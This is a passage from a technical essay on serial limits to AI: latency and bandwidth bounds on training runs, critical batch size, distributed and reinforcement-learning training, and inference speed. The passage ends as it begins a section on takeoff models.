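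A better experiment would use one model trained both to reason in long chains and to combine short ones. It would vary the number and length of chains separately, and report accuracy for equal numbers of operations and again for equal elapsed time. Both comparisons are needed because, with enough chips, eight short chains finish long before one chain eight times as long, even if they use the same number of operations. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they counted tokens instead of operations, and the longest chains they tested on s1.1 had 8,192 tokens. Wen and colleagues found that chains longer than that still helped on harder problems.

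## How latency limits the size of a training run

Elapsed time limits training as well as answering, because a laboratory that wants a model within a few months can fit in only so many optimizer steps. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run would reach this limit at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is much larger than any run so far. But they found that moving data within and between chips becomes a serious problem at about a thousandth of that size.

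### Dividing a step among chips

Engineers can divide a training step among chips in four ways. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the batch, and the groups then average their gradients, which describe how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices, so each chip computes part of the layer's output. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. Expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, spreads the small networks within a layer across chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that these are the only ways, because engineers can only split a matrix multiplication by tokens or by width, or give different multiplications to different chips.

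Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers among groups of chips, but every token still passes through the layers in order. Suppose ten groups each hold a tenth of the layers. If the whole batch moves through together, one group works while nine wait. If engineers cut the batch into 90 slices, the first group can start on the second slice as soon as it has passed on the first, and each group is idle only 9% of the time. This increases the number of tokens the machine processes per second but doesn't get any token through the layers faster.

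The methods work best in combination. In a simple case where only network traffic matters, the most efficient way to use 16 times as many chips is to double data parallelism, double pipeline parallelism and quadruple tensor parallelism. But no combination lets a layer start before the layer below has finished, or a training step start before the previous step has updated the weights.

### The minimum training time

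Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a simplified transformer in which each layer does two matrix multiplications in a row. The forward pass through L layers is then a chain of 2L multiplications, and the backward pass adds another 2L. (The backward pass also computes the changes to the weights, but the layer below does not need those, so other chips can compute them on the side.) Let t_L be the shortest time in which the chips can do one multiplication and exchange the results. If the run processes D tokens in batches of b tokens, it takes D/b steps, so

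minimum training time = 4 · L · t_L · (D/b)

On Nvidia's A100 chip, even a tiny matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds with standard software, because starting the program and fetching the data take time. Sending results to other chips also takes microseconds, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set t_L at 9 microseconds.

With 100 layers, a step then takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, which leaves time for about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla results suggest about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest model that fits has

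(b/L) × (training time / (80 · t_L)) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. A larger run of this kind cannot finish in three months, however many chips it uses.

The limit on total compute grows with the square of the training time, because a longer run allows both more data and a larger model. Doubling the time quadruples the limit, and so does halving t_L. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think t_L could fall to about 0.9 microseconds at best, which is only several times as long as a chip takes to read from its own memory. That would raise the limit a hundredfold. Because the limit depends on the squares of these quantities, they consider their estimate reliable only to within a factor of 10 to 100.

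A run that reaches this limit wastes most of its chips' capacity. To keep every chip busy, engineers have to cut the batch into about 2L slices, and each chip does six multiplications per slice. A step then takes 12 · L · t_L, three times as long, so the largest run possible at good efficiency is one-ninth the size, about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The formula also depends on how developers use their compute. If they train a smaller model on 200 tokens per parameter, the same number of tokens fits into three months, but the limit on total compute falls to a tenth. In a mixture-of-experts model where each token uses one of the E experts in a layer, the limit falls by a factor of E if the batch stays the same. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph guess that the largest useful batch grows as the square root of E, which would cancel this effect, but they found little evidence either way.

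### Bandwidth becomes a problem first

Bandwidth, the rate at which chips and networks can move data, becomes a problem because each chip does less work per step as runs grow. A run with 100 times the compute needs 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time. But its model has only ten times as many parameters, so with the same batch size, each step contains only ten times as much work. Each chip therefore does a tenth as much work per step.

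Small shares of the work are inefficient because arithmetic shrinks faster than data movement. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes n³ multiplications but involves only about 3n² numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so with 8-bit numbers its arithmetic units start to sit idle for lack of data when the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows. The links between chips are even slower than memory.

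Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s and found that in runs larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the chips fell below 80% of the efficiency that a single chip can sustain. They also simulated better hardware.

| Hardware | Run at which efficiency falls below 80% |
|---|---|
| H100s with standard networks | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
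| The fastest links between all chips, not just groups of eight | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The bandwidth limit is much softer than the latency limit, past which extra chips add nothing. Past the bandwidth limit, efficiency falls roughly as the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. In the cube-root case, eight times as many chips still do four times as much work per second, so a laboratory can get past the limit by spending more. A laboratory may run out of money before it reaches either limit, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at rental prices from September 2024.

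### How close are today's runs?

As of September 2026, the largest training run in the public database of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Laboratories no longer publish most such figures, so there may have been larger runs. A comment on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* estimates that 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% efficiency would deliver 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have each trained a model of about this size. Another LessWrong post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, projects 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028.

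| Training run | Bandwidth limit is higher by | Latency limit is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | 40 times | 40,000 times |
| Estimate for the largest run of 2026 (1.3 × 10²⁷) | 15 times | 15,000 times |
| Forecast for 2028 (2 × 10²⁸) | Already reached | 1,000 times |

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. If growth continues at that rate from the 2026 estimate, runs will reach the bandwidth limit for H100s in less than two years and the latency limit in about six. Newer chips with faster links should raise the bandwidth limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that the best networks on sale in 2024 would allow efficient runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP.

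Latency currently has little effect on training. A single matrix multiplication in a large run takes one to ten milliseconds, hundreds of times longer than t_L. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, the minimum time is only about ten hours. Such a run takes months mostly because of a shortage of chips.

The largest training run is not always the most important one. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Larger data centres can also run many training jobs side by side, and neither limit prevents this gain in throughput. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a single Microsoft site to manage more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end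 of 2027.

Laboratories have also scaled up by training for longer. According to Epoch AI's *longest training run*, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, developers will have to use more chips at once to keep compute growing at the same rate, which will bring them closer to both limits.

### How large can a batch be?

Apart from time and hardware, the latency limit depends only on b/L, the ratio of batch size to number of layers. The bandwidth limit depends on the square of that ratio. Doubling the batch or halving the number of layers therefore allows four times as much compute in either case. The depth experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on how fast the number of layers should grow, but the larger uncertainty is how far batches can grow.

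Larger batches help because the gradient from a batch is only an estimate, much as a poll estimates the opinion of a whole country. Averaging over more text makes it more accurate, so the optimizer can safely take a larger step. Once the estimate is accurate, more text hardly improves it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, and their colleagues at OpenAI worked out where this happens. If G is the true gradient, H the curvature of the loss and Σ the covariance of the gradients of individual examples, a step of size ε changes the loss on average by about

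−ε|G|² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where B is the batch size. The last term is the damage done by noise, and it shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of ε, the progress made in one step is

maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

B_noise is called the gradient noise scale. If the curvature is the same in every direction, it is the total variance of the examples' gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Doubling the batch size nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is much smaller than B_noise, but adds almost nothing when the batch is much larger.

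Over a whole run, this leads to a tradeoff between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min. E_min is the amount of data needed with very small batches, and S_min is the number of steps needed with batches of unlimited size.

| Batch size | Data needed | Steps needed |
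|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |
| The critical size | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| Ten times the critical size | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice as many steps as S_min, the number it would need with unlimited batch size. Even a laboratory that wastes most of its compute on larger batches can at most halve the number of steps from there, so S_min measures how serial the training is.

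The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on eight kinds of task, from recognizing digits to playing the video game Dota 2. It also grew as the loss fell. As a model improves, the gradients from different examples vary more relative to their average, so the optimizer needs more examples to estimate that average.

### The limit under two rules for batch size

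Erdil and Schneider-Joseph forecast how the critical batch size will grow by assuming that it is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a perfect model would avoid. They assume this because a model whose predictions are almost as good as possible is hard to tell apart from a perfect one, so it takes more text to find out how to improve it. In the Chinchilla models, the reducible loss shrinks roughly as compute^(−1/6), so the critical batch size should grow roughly as compute^(1/6). A run with a million times the compute could therefore use batches ten times as large.

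Direct measurements suggest faster growth. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters at many batch sizes and counted the steps each needed to reach the same loss. They define the critical batch size as the one at which training takes 20% more steps than it would under perfect scaling. On the curve above, this stricter definition gives a batch about a fifth as large as McCandlish and colleagues' does. The critical batch size grew when a model trained on more data, but hardly changed across model sizes when the amount of data was fixed. Adding layers had the same effect as adding width.

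For a model with 302 million parameters, the fit was

critical batch size = 22.91 · D^0.47 tokens

where D is the number of training tokens. For 10 trillion tokens, this gives batches of about 30 million tokens, while growth as compute^(1/6) gives about 9 million for a compute-optimal model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the fit to choose batch sizes for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, staying 20% below it to be safe.

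The table shows the latency limit for three months of training under each rule, with the other assumptions unchanged. In the last column, the number of layers increases as N^0.27, the rate Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found in the Chinchilla models.

| Batch size | 100 layers | Layers grow as N^0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 million tokens | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Grows as compute^(1/6) | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10³² FLOP |
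| 22.91 · D^0.47 | 7 × 10³⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP |

The original estimate holds batch size and depth fixed because they grow at similar rates and their effects roughly cancel. But the small difference between those rates raises the limit about tenfold for runs that large. With the later fit, latency would stop mattering in practice. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that a run of 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

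The bandwidth limit is just as sensitive to how batch size grows with compute. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the best batch size grows as compute^0.33. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this rule into their simulation, the training run size at which H100s lose efficiency rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

These results extrapolate far beyond the data. The longest training runs that Zhang and colleagues used in their fit had about 25 billion tokens, while the last entry in the table assumes about 4 × 10¹⁷ tokens, with batches of more than 4 billion. Nobody knows whether batches that large would work. The calculation is better evidence that the latency limit is uncertain by many factors of ten than that it is too high to matter.

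Under either rule, the number of steps still grows with the amount of data, but larger batches slow that growth. If the critical batch size increases as D^0.47, the number of steps increases as D^0.53, so ten times the data takes about 3.4 times as many steps.

### Newer measurements

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) confirmed with hundreds of runs that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and not on the size of the model. In the same paper, a model with 610 million parameters reached a loss of 2.563 with 252 sequences per batch. With 8,064 sequences per batch and the same data, and therefore far fewer steps, its loss was higher, at 2.891, even after tuning. The paper recommends small models trained on more data when time is short, because small models have faster steps and more data allows larger batches. Near the latency limit, though, a small model would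 be faster only if it had fewer layers.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during a run. They resumed training OLMo language models from several points in the run, for 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of what smaller batches achieved. The critical size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). The results were similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the measured critical size. Its derivation assumes a simpler optimizer than the ones developers use for language models.

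A run can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them as it goes. Merrill and colleagues did this with the smaller model, doubling the batch size twice, and reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the number of sequential steps without losing quality, at least for a model of this size. However, if the levelling off means that batches can never usefully exceed 17 million tokens, the latency limit for 100 layers is about 4 × 10³² FLOP, however much data there is. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve fits the roughly square-root growth that others have found.

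The critical batch size also seems to depend on how developers train. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied runs that hold the learning rate constant for most of training, as many developers now do. Small batches needed less data to reach a moderate loss, but large batches needed less to reach a low one, which contradicts the tradeoff formula. However, Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size, and small batches usually need a lower one, which may explain part of the result. In a separate test, raising the batch from 2 million to 6 million tokens during training gave a lower loss than a constant 4 million.

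The usable batch size also depends on the optimizer. Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of one weight at a time, appears to tolerate larger batches than the standard AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on a trillion tokens, at twice the batch size of an AdamW baseline. It did better than the baseline when the batch size was increased gradually at the start. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained with Muon. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens did almost as well with batches of 2 million tokens as with batches of 256,000. Zhang and colleagues' fit gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens for that much data, though they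 use a different criterion.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives batch size and steps separate terms in a formula for the loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. If the formula is right, no increase in batch size can make up for too few steps, because C/K^γ doesn't depend on batch size. The formula by Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues has a similar term for network depth. From 246 combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps, Schaipp calculates that the best batch size for a fixed amount of data D is 0.667 · D^0.566. Earlier estimates of this exponent range from 0.38 to 0.69. One reason for caution is that the fit puts E, the loss that no model can avoid, at about zero, although nobody can predict text perfectly.

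### Training across distant sites

Power shortages and the size of new clusters give developers a reason to spread a training run over several data centres, but this makes it harder to move data. The gradients for a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which would take 16 seconds to send over a link of one terabit per second. If each step takes ten seconds of computing, exchanging gradients after every step would more than double the training time.

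Distance also adds latency. A signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which is negligible next to a ten-second step but longer than the 3.6-millisecond step at the latency limit. Waiting for one such signal per step would cut the largest possible run to about a sixth of its size.

DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges rare. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps. The sites then average their changes to the weights, apply the average to a shared copy, and start again from that copy. With ten-second steps, the 16-second exchange happens once every 5,000 seconds and adds 0.3% to the training time. In the original experiments, eight copies that exchanged results every 500 steps did about as well as ordinary training, but the models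 had at most 400 million parameters.

Charles and colleagues at Google published scaling laws for DiLoCo in 2025, based on models with up to a few billion parameters. The loss fell predictably as the models grew, and the disadvantage of splitting training among several copies, compared with ordinary training, shrank. The best batch size was also larger than in ordinary training. If these trends hold for the largest models, separate data centres could work on one run almost as well as a single site.

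DiLoCo mainly relieves the bandwidth limit, because each copy still takes its 500 steps in order. Adding sites reduces the number of sequential steps only if the averaged model learns more from each round and so needs fewer rounds. As with larger batches, this works only up to a point. Copies that start from the same weights and see similar text learn many of the same things, and averaging counts this shared progress only once.

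### Waiting for the longest answer

Steps take much longer in reinforcement learning than in training on existing text, because the model has to write its answers first. In the simplest arrangement, the program gives the model a batch of problems, waits for all the answers, updates the weights and starts the next batch. Each step therefore takes at least as long as writing the longest answer.

Suppose the longest answer in each batch has 100,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second. Each training step then takes 1,000 seconds, and 10,000 steps take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, not counting the time to score the answers and update the weights. With more chips, the model could write more answers at once, but the run would take just as long. The minimum step for training on existing text is 3.6 milliseconds, which is almost 300,000 times shorter.

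Long tasks make the problem worse. If the model has to run programs for an hour before it gets a score, 10,000 training steps take more than a year. Much of the hardware may also sit idle. When most answers have 10,000 tokens and a few have 100,000, most of the batch finishes in 100 seconds, and the chips that generated it are unused for the next 900.

Larger batches can reduce the number of steps here too. McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to be larger in complex reinforcement learning, because chance events affect the score and it is hard to tell which actions contributed to it. Batches for the Dota 2 player did contain millions of game moments. But a larger batch is more likely to contain an unusually long answer, so each step may take longer.

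Asynchronous training removes most of the waiting. Some chips generate answers continuously, while others update the weights whenever enough finished answers have arrived. If that happens every 100 seconds, 10,000 updates take less than 12 days instead of 116. AReaL, an open system from 2025, works this way, with reported speed-ups of more than 2.5 times over synchronous training in the best case. Other systems pause unfinished answers and resume them in a later step, or update the model's weights while it is still generating an answer.

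The drawback is that the model is trained on answers written by an older version of itself. In the example, the model is updated ten times while a 1,000-second answer is being written. The current model might no longer make the mistakes in that answer, so correcting them is partly wasted effort. Training programs can give each answer more or less weight depending on how likely the current model would be to write it. This works well if the two versions are similar but becomes less reliable the more they differ, so developers usually limit how old an answer may be.

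Asynchronous training also does not shorten the time needed to learn from a long answer and then try again. If each attempt takes 1,000 seconds, a 12-day run can make 10,000 updates but has time for only about 1,000 rounds in which the model writes an answer, learns from it and writes another. If a skill takes 10,000 such rounds to learn, the run still takes 116 days unless the model writes faster.

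## How fast a model can think

The number of tokens a model can write per second affects both how long these rounds take and how long a user waits for an answer. Adding chips helps only up to a point, because the model has to write its tokens in sequence.

### What sets the time per token

In every forward pass, the chips work through the layers in order, read the weights from memory, and exchange results with one another.

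The order of the layers gives a lower bound. Writing a token needs only the forward pass, which in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified transformer is a chain of two multiplications for each of the L layers, so

minimum time per token = 2 · L · t_L

With 100 layers and their estimate of 9 microseconds for t_L, each token takes 1.8 milliseconds, which is about 550 tokens a second. According to Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, an ordinary layer has four multiplications in a row rather than two, which would halve the speed. Designers can reduce the four to two by running attention alongside the rest of the layer instead of before it.

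Memory sets a second bound. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights at the speed of one chip would take 42 milliseconds, which allows only 24 tokens a second. Spreading the weights over more chips shortens the reading, but more chips then have to combine their results after each multiplication. Erdil's simplest formula for the total is

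time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√chips − 1) + bytes of weights / (chips × bandwidth)

For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, this gives:

| H100s | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Using more than about 26 chips makes the model slower, so spending more on chips beyond that point doesn't buy speed. The formula leaves out the fixed time needed to start each operation, so real speeds are lower than it predicts.

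With the best number of chips, the time per token grows in proportion to the number of layers but only as the two-thirds power of their width. Depth therefore slows a model more than width does. If the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the number of parameters, the time per token grows as the square root of the number of parameters. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well, taking 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters respectively.

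### Why clock speed misleads

A GPU's clock ticks more than a billion times a second, and neurons typically fire at most 100 times a second. Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that this ten-million-fold difference does not show how much faster AI thinks than people, because no useful computation finishes in one tick. On an A100, fetching a number from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and even the smallest matrix multiplication takes more than 6,000. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers does at least 200 of these in a row, so each token takes 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks, and the model produces 50 tokens a second.

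Companies now offer much higher speeds, partly by using their chips less efficiently. An engineer who commented on the post thought that hardware with a separate multiplier for every weight could run a model about a million times faster than the brain. For a model with 175 billion weights, the hardware would need roughly 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has. Another commenter objected that signals would take too long to cross that much silicon. The proposal is speculative, and the model's layers would still have to run in order.

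### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Providers process requests in batches because one reading of the weights can serve many users. In the simplest case, an H100 with 16-bit weights can serve about 300 users before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Up to that point, each extra user makes tokens cheaper without slowing anyone down.

In practice, large batches slow everyone down earlier. Each user's intermediate results must travel between the chips, so communication time grows with the batch. The model also stores numbers for every earlier token in a conversation and reads them back for each new token, separately for each conversation. For Mistral Large 2, a conversation of 100,000 tokens adds 36 gigabytes of reading per new token, so seven such conversations require more reading than the model's 244 gigabytes of weights.

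Erdil calculates that 24 H100s can run Llama 3 70B, with 8-bit weights, at up to 189 tokens a second for a single user. Alternatively, 21 of those chips could run 408 copies at 107 tokens a second each. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost about $70 in the first case and 27 cents in the second. The single user gets tokens about 1.8 times as fast but pays about 260 times as much for each one.

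Commercial fast modes are nowhere near that extreme. The table uses the prices for GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

| Service | Price per million output tokens | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within 8 hours | $24 | |
| Answer within 2 hours | $28 | |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | Up to 2.5 times standard |
| Ultrafast | $120, rising to $240 in March 2027 | Up to 8 times standard (GPT-6 Astra) |

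The figure of 2.5 comes from OpenAI's *Fast mode*, and the figure of 8 comes from *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). Anthropic also charges $80 for a fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the standard price as $40.

If these prices are proportional to costs, the same chips generate half as many tokens in fast mode. Each copy of the model generates tokens 2.5 times faster, so the chips can run only a fifth as many copies. At eight times the speed and six times the price, they can run one forty-eighth as many.

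But prices also depend on engineering and competition. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison, 2026). Later that year, it charged $50 per million output tokens for fast mode on Claude Opus 4.8, a third of the fast-mode price on the previous two models.

### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding lets a model write several tokens per forward pass without changing the probabilities of what it writes.

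1. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens, say five.
2. The large model reads all five in one pass and computes the probability it would have given each.
3. The program goes through the draft in order. If the large model gives a token probability p and the small model gave it q, the program keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement, favouring tokens that the small model had made too unlikely.

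If the program accepts each token with probability α and the small model drafts γ tokens, each round produces on average

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α) tokens

For α = 0.8 and γ = 5, the average is about 3.4 tokens per round. Suppose a pass takes 10 milliseconds in the large model and 1 millisecond in the small one. A round then takes 15 milliseconds, or about 4.5 milliseconds per token, which is 2.2 times as fast as the large model alone. Longer drafts add little speed, because the average for this α can never exceed five tokens per round.

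Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. He calculates that speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, at about the same cost per token. The gain comes from tokens that a small model can predict, so if every step of a problem were hard to predict, the large model would still need about one pass per token.

Diffusion language models also write several tokens per pass, but without checking them against a model that writes one at a time. Mercury 2, a diffusion model from Inception Labs, was the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* in mid-2026, at 939 tokens a second. The next fastest reached 436. None of the four fastest models was among the four most capable.

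For a diffusion model, tokens per second is a poor measure of serial speed. If such a model fills in ten tokens per pass, 939 tokens a second is about 94 passes a second. The proofs about masked diffusion showed that filling in more tokens at once does not replace sequential steps on problems that need them.

### Smaller models and faster memory

By the square-root rule, a dense model with a quarter of the parameters runs about twice as fast. Either halving the bits per weight or doubling the memory bandwidth reduces the time per token by only about 20%, because neither shortens the communication between chips.

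Mixture-of-experts models are especially fast when they serve one user. If each token uses one in 32 of the experts, the model reads only 3% of the expert weights to process a single user's token. But different users' tokens use different experts, so if the choices are independent, the model reads 64% of the weights for a batch of 32 users and 96% for a batch of 100. In a large batch, the model still does less arithmetic than it would if every token used every expert, but it reads almost as much memory.

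Newer GPUs have raised serial speed slowly. Erdil estimates that, without speculative decoding, Llama 3 70B can generate at most 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. Peak arithmetic speed rose about eightfold over those three generations.

Another approach is to keep the weights on the chip. Groq's processors read their on-chip memory at up to 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times as fast as an H100 reads its own memory. But each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so Llama 3 70B needs about 300 of them even with 8-bit weights. In 2024, Groq served models two to three times as fast as the best provider using Nvidia chips. This gain is far smaller than the difference in bandwidth, as one would expect if communication and running the layers in order take up much of the time.

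Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, so more of the communication stays on one piece of silicon. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens a second on this hardware, up to 14 times the standard speed. That is 1.3 milliseconds per token, less than the 1.8-millisecond bound for 100 layers. The difference may arise because the model has fewer layers, the hardware finishes each multiplication sooner, or the system writes more than one token per pass. Models can also gain speed without special hardware. Harris describes GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode as running on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which are general-purpose AI chips.

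### Speeds in 2026

Some of the speeds below are direct figures, and others follow from companies' published comparisons. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* gives speeds the company guarantees 99% of the time. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, compares Sol's 750 tokens a second with Artificial Analysis's figures for two Claude models.

| System | Tokens per second | Basis |
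|---|---|---|
| Mercury 2 | 939 | Independent test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | OpenAI |
| HyperNova 60B | 436 | Independent test |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast | About 150 | A fifth of Sol Ultrafast, according to Er |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast | More than 80 | OpenAI's guarantee |
| Claude Fable 5 | About 68 | An eleventh of Sol Ultrafast, according to Er |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | About 54 | A fourteenth of Sol Ultrafast |

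Speeds are still rising. Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1.

### Tokens, words and thoughts

People typically read silently at about four words a second, speak at two or three, and type at about one if they are fast. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a model producing 50 tokens a second writes roughly 38 words a second. That is about nine times as fast as a person reads, though Erdil's post calls it "not too far from human reading speed". At 750 tokens a second, a model writes about 140 times as fast as a person reads.

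The post concludes that models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. It estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, while a forward pass takes 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, so the brain's capacity would be enough for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But this compares throughput, and people cannot carry out a single chain of written reasoning at anything like that speed.

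Counting sequential steps gives a more relevant comparison, though still a rough one. At five milliseconds per neuron, the brain has time for 200 steps a second. A model with 100 layers runs through 5,000 layers a second at 50 tokens a second, and 75,000 at 750 tokens a second. By this count, the model is 25 to 375 times as fast as the brain, far less than ten million times. But nobody knows how much one neuron's response or one layer contributes to a thought.

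Tokens are also hard to convert into thoughts. A person may see the answer to a problem without putting anything into words, and a model may write hundreds of tokens checking a step that was already right. The number of tokens needed for the same work also varies between models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A model that needs half as many tokens for the same work takes half the time at the same writing speed.

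A fairer comparison is the time a person and a model each take to do the same task equally well. By this measure, the machine is not always faster. As a commenter on Erdil's post pointed out, chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 could match the best human players only if they had far more time.

### Thinking and waiting

An AI agent alternates between writing tokens and waiting for tools, such as web searches, test suites and experiments. Writing tokens faster doesn't shorten the waiting, so Amdahl's law applies, with waiting as the serial share. The table shows how much sooner the whole task finishes when the model writes tokens faster.

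| Share of time spent waiting | Writing 2.5 times faster | 8 times faster | 14 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 times | 4.7 times | 6.1 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 1.06 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Public measurements of this share are scarce, and it must vary widely between tasks. Suppose a coding agent writes 2,000 tokens and then runs tests for 30 seconds. At 54 tokens a second, it writes for 37 seconds and waits for 45% of the cycle. At 750 tokens a second, it writes for less than three seconds and waits for 92% of the cycle. The faster cycle takes about half as long, and any further speedup has to come almost entirely from faster tests.

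OpenAI gives an example from its own research. Staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and the company expects Ultrafast mode to allow several rounds in a working day. This is plausible if most of the delay comes from the model gathering data, writing code and summarizing results. If an experiment itself takes eight hours to run, a faster model can plan the next one sooner but still has to wait for the result. (How much this slows AI research as a whole also depends on how many experiments can run side by side.)

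Anthropic recommends fast mode for interactive work such as live debugging, and standard mode for long autonomous tasks "where speed matters less". That advice makes sense when a cheaper, slower agent can work overnight, but less so when other work cannot start until the agent finishes.

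## Serial limits in models of takeoff

Waiting for experiments also affects how quickly AI could improve itself. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Automating AI research would supply far more researchers, who would also think faster than people. Forecasts of takeoff depend on how much the extra researchers and the faster thinking would each help.

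### The parallelization penalty

Most models start from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general. Let A be the level of technology, here the quality of AI software, and R the research effort that goes into it. Then

rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

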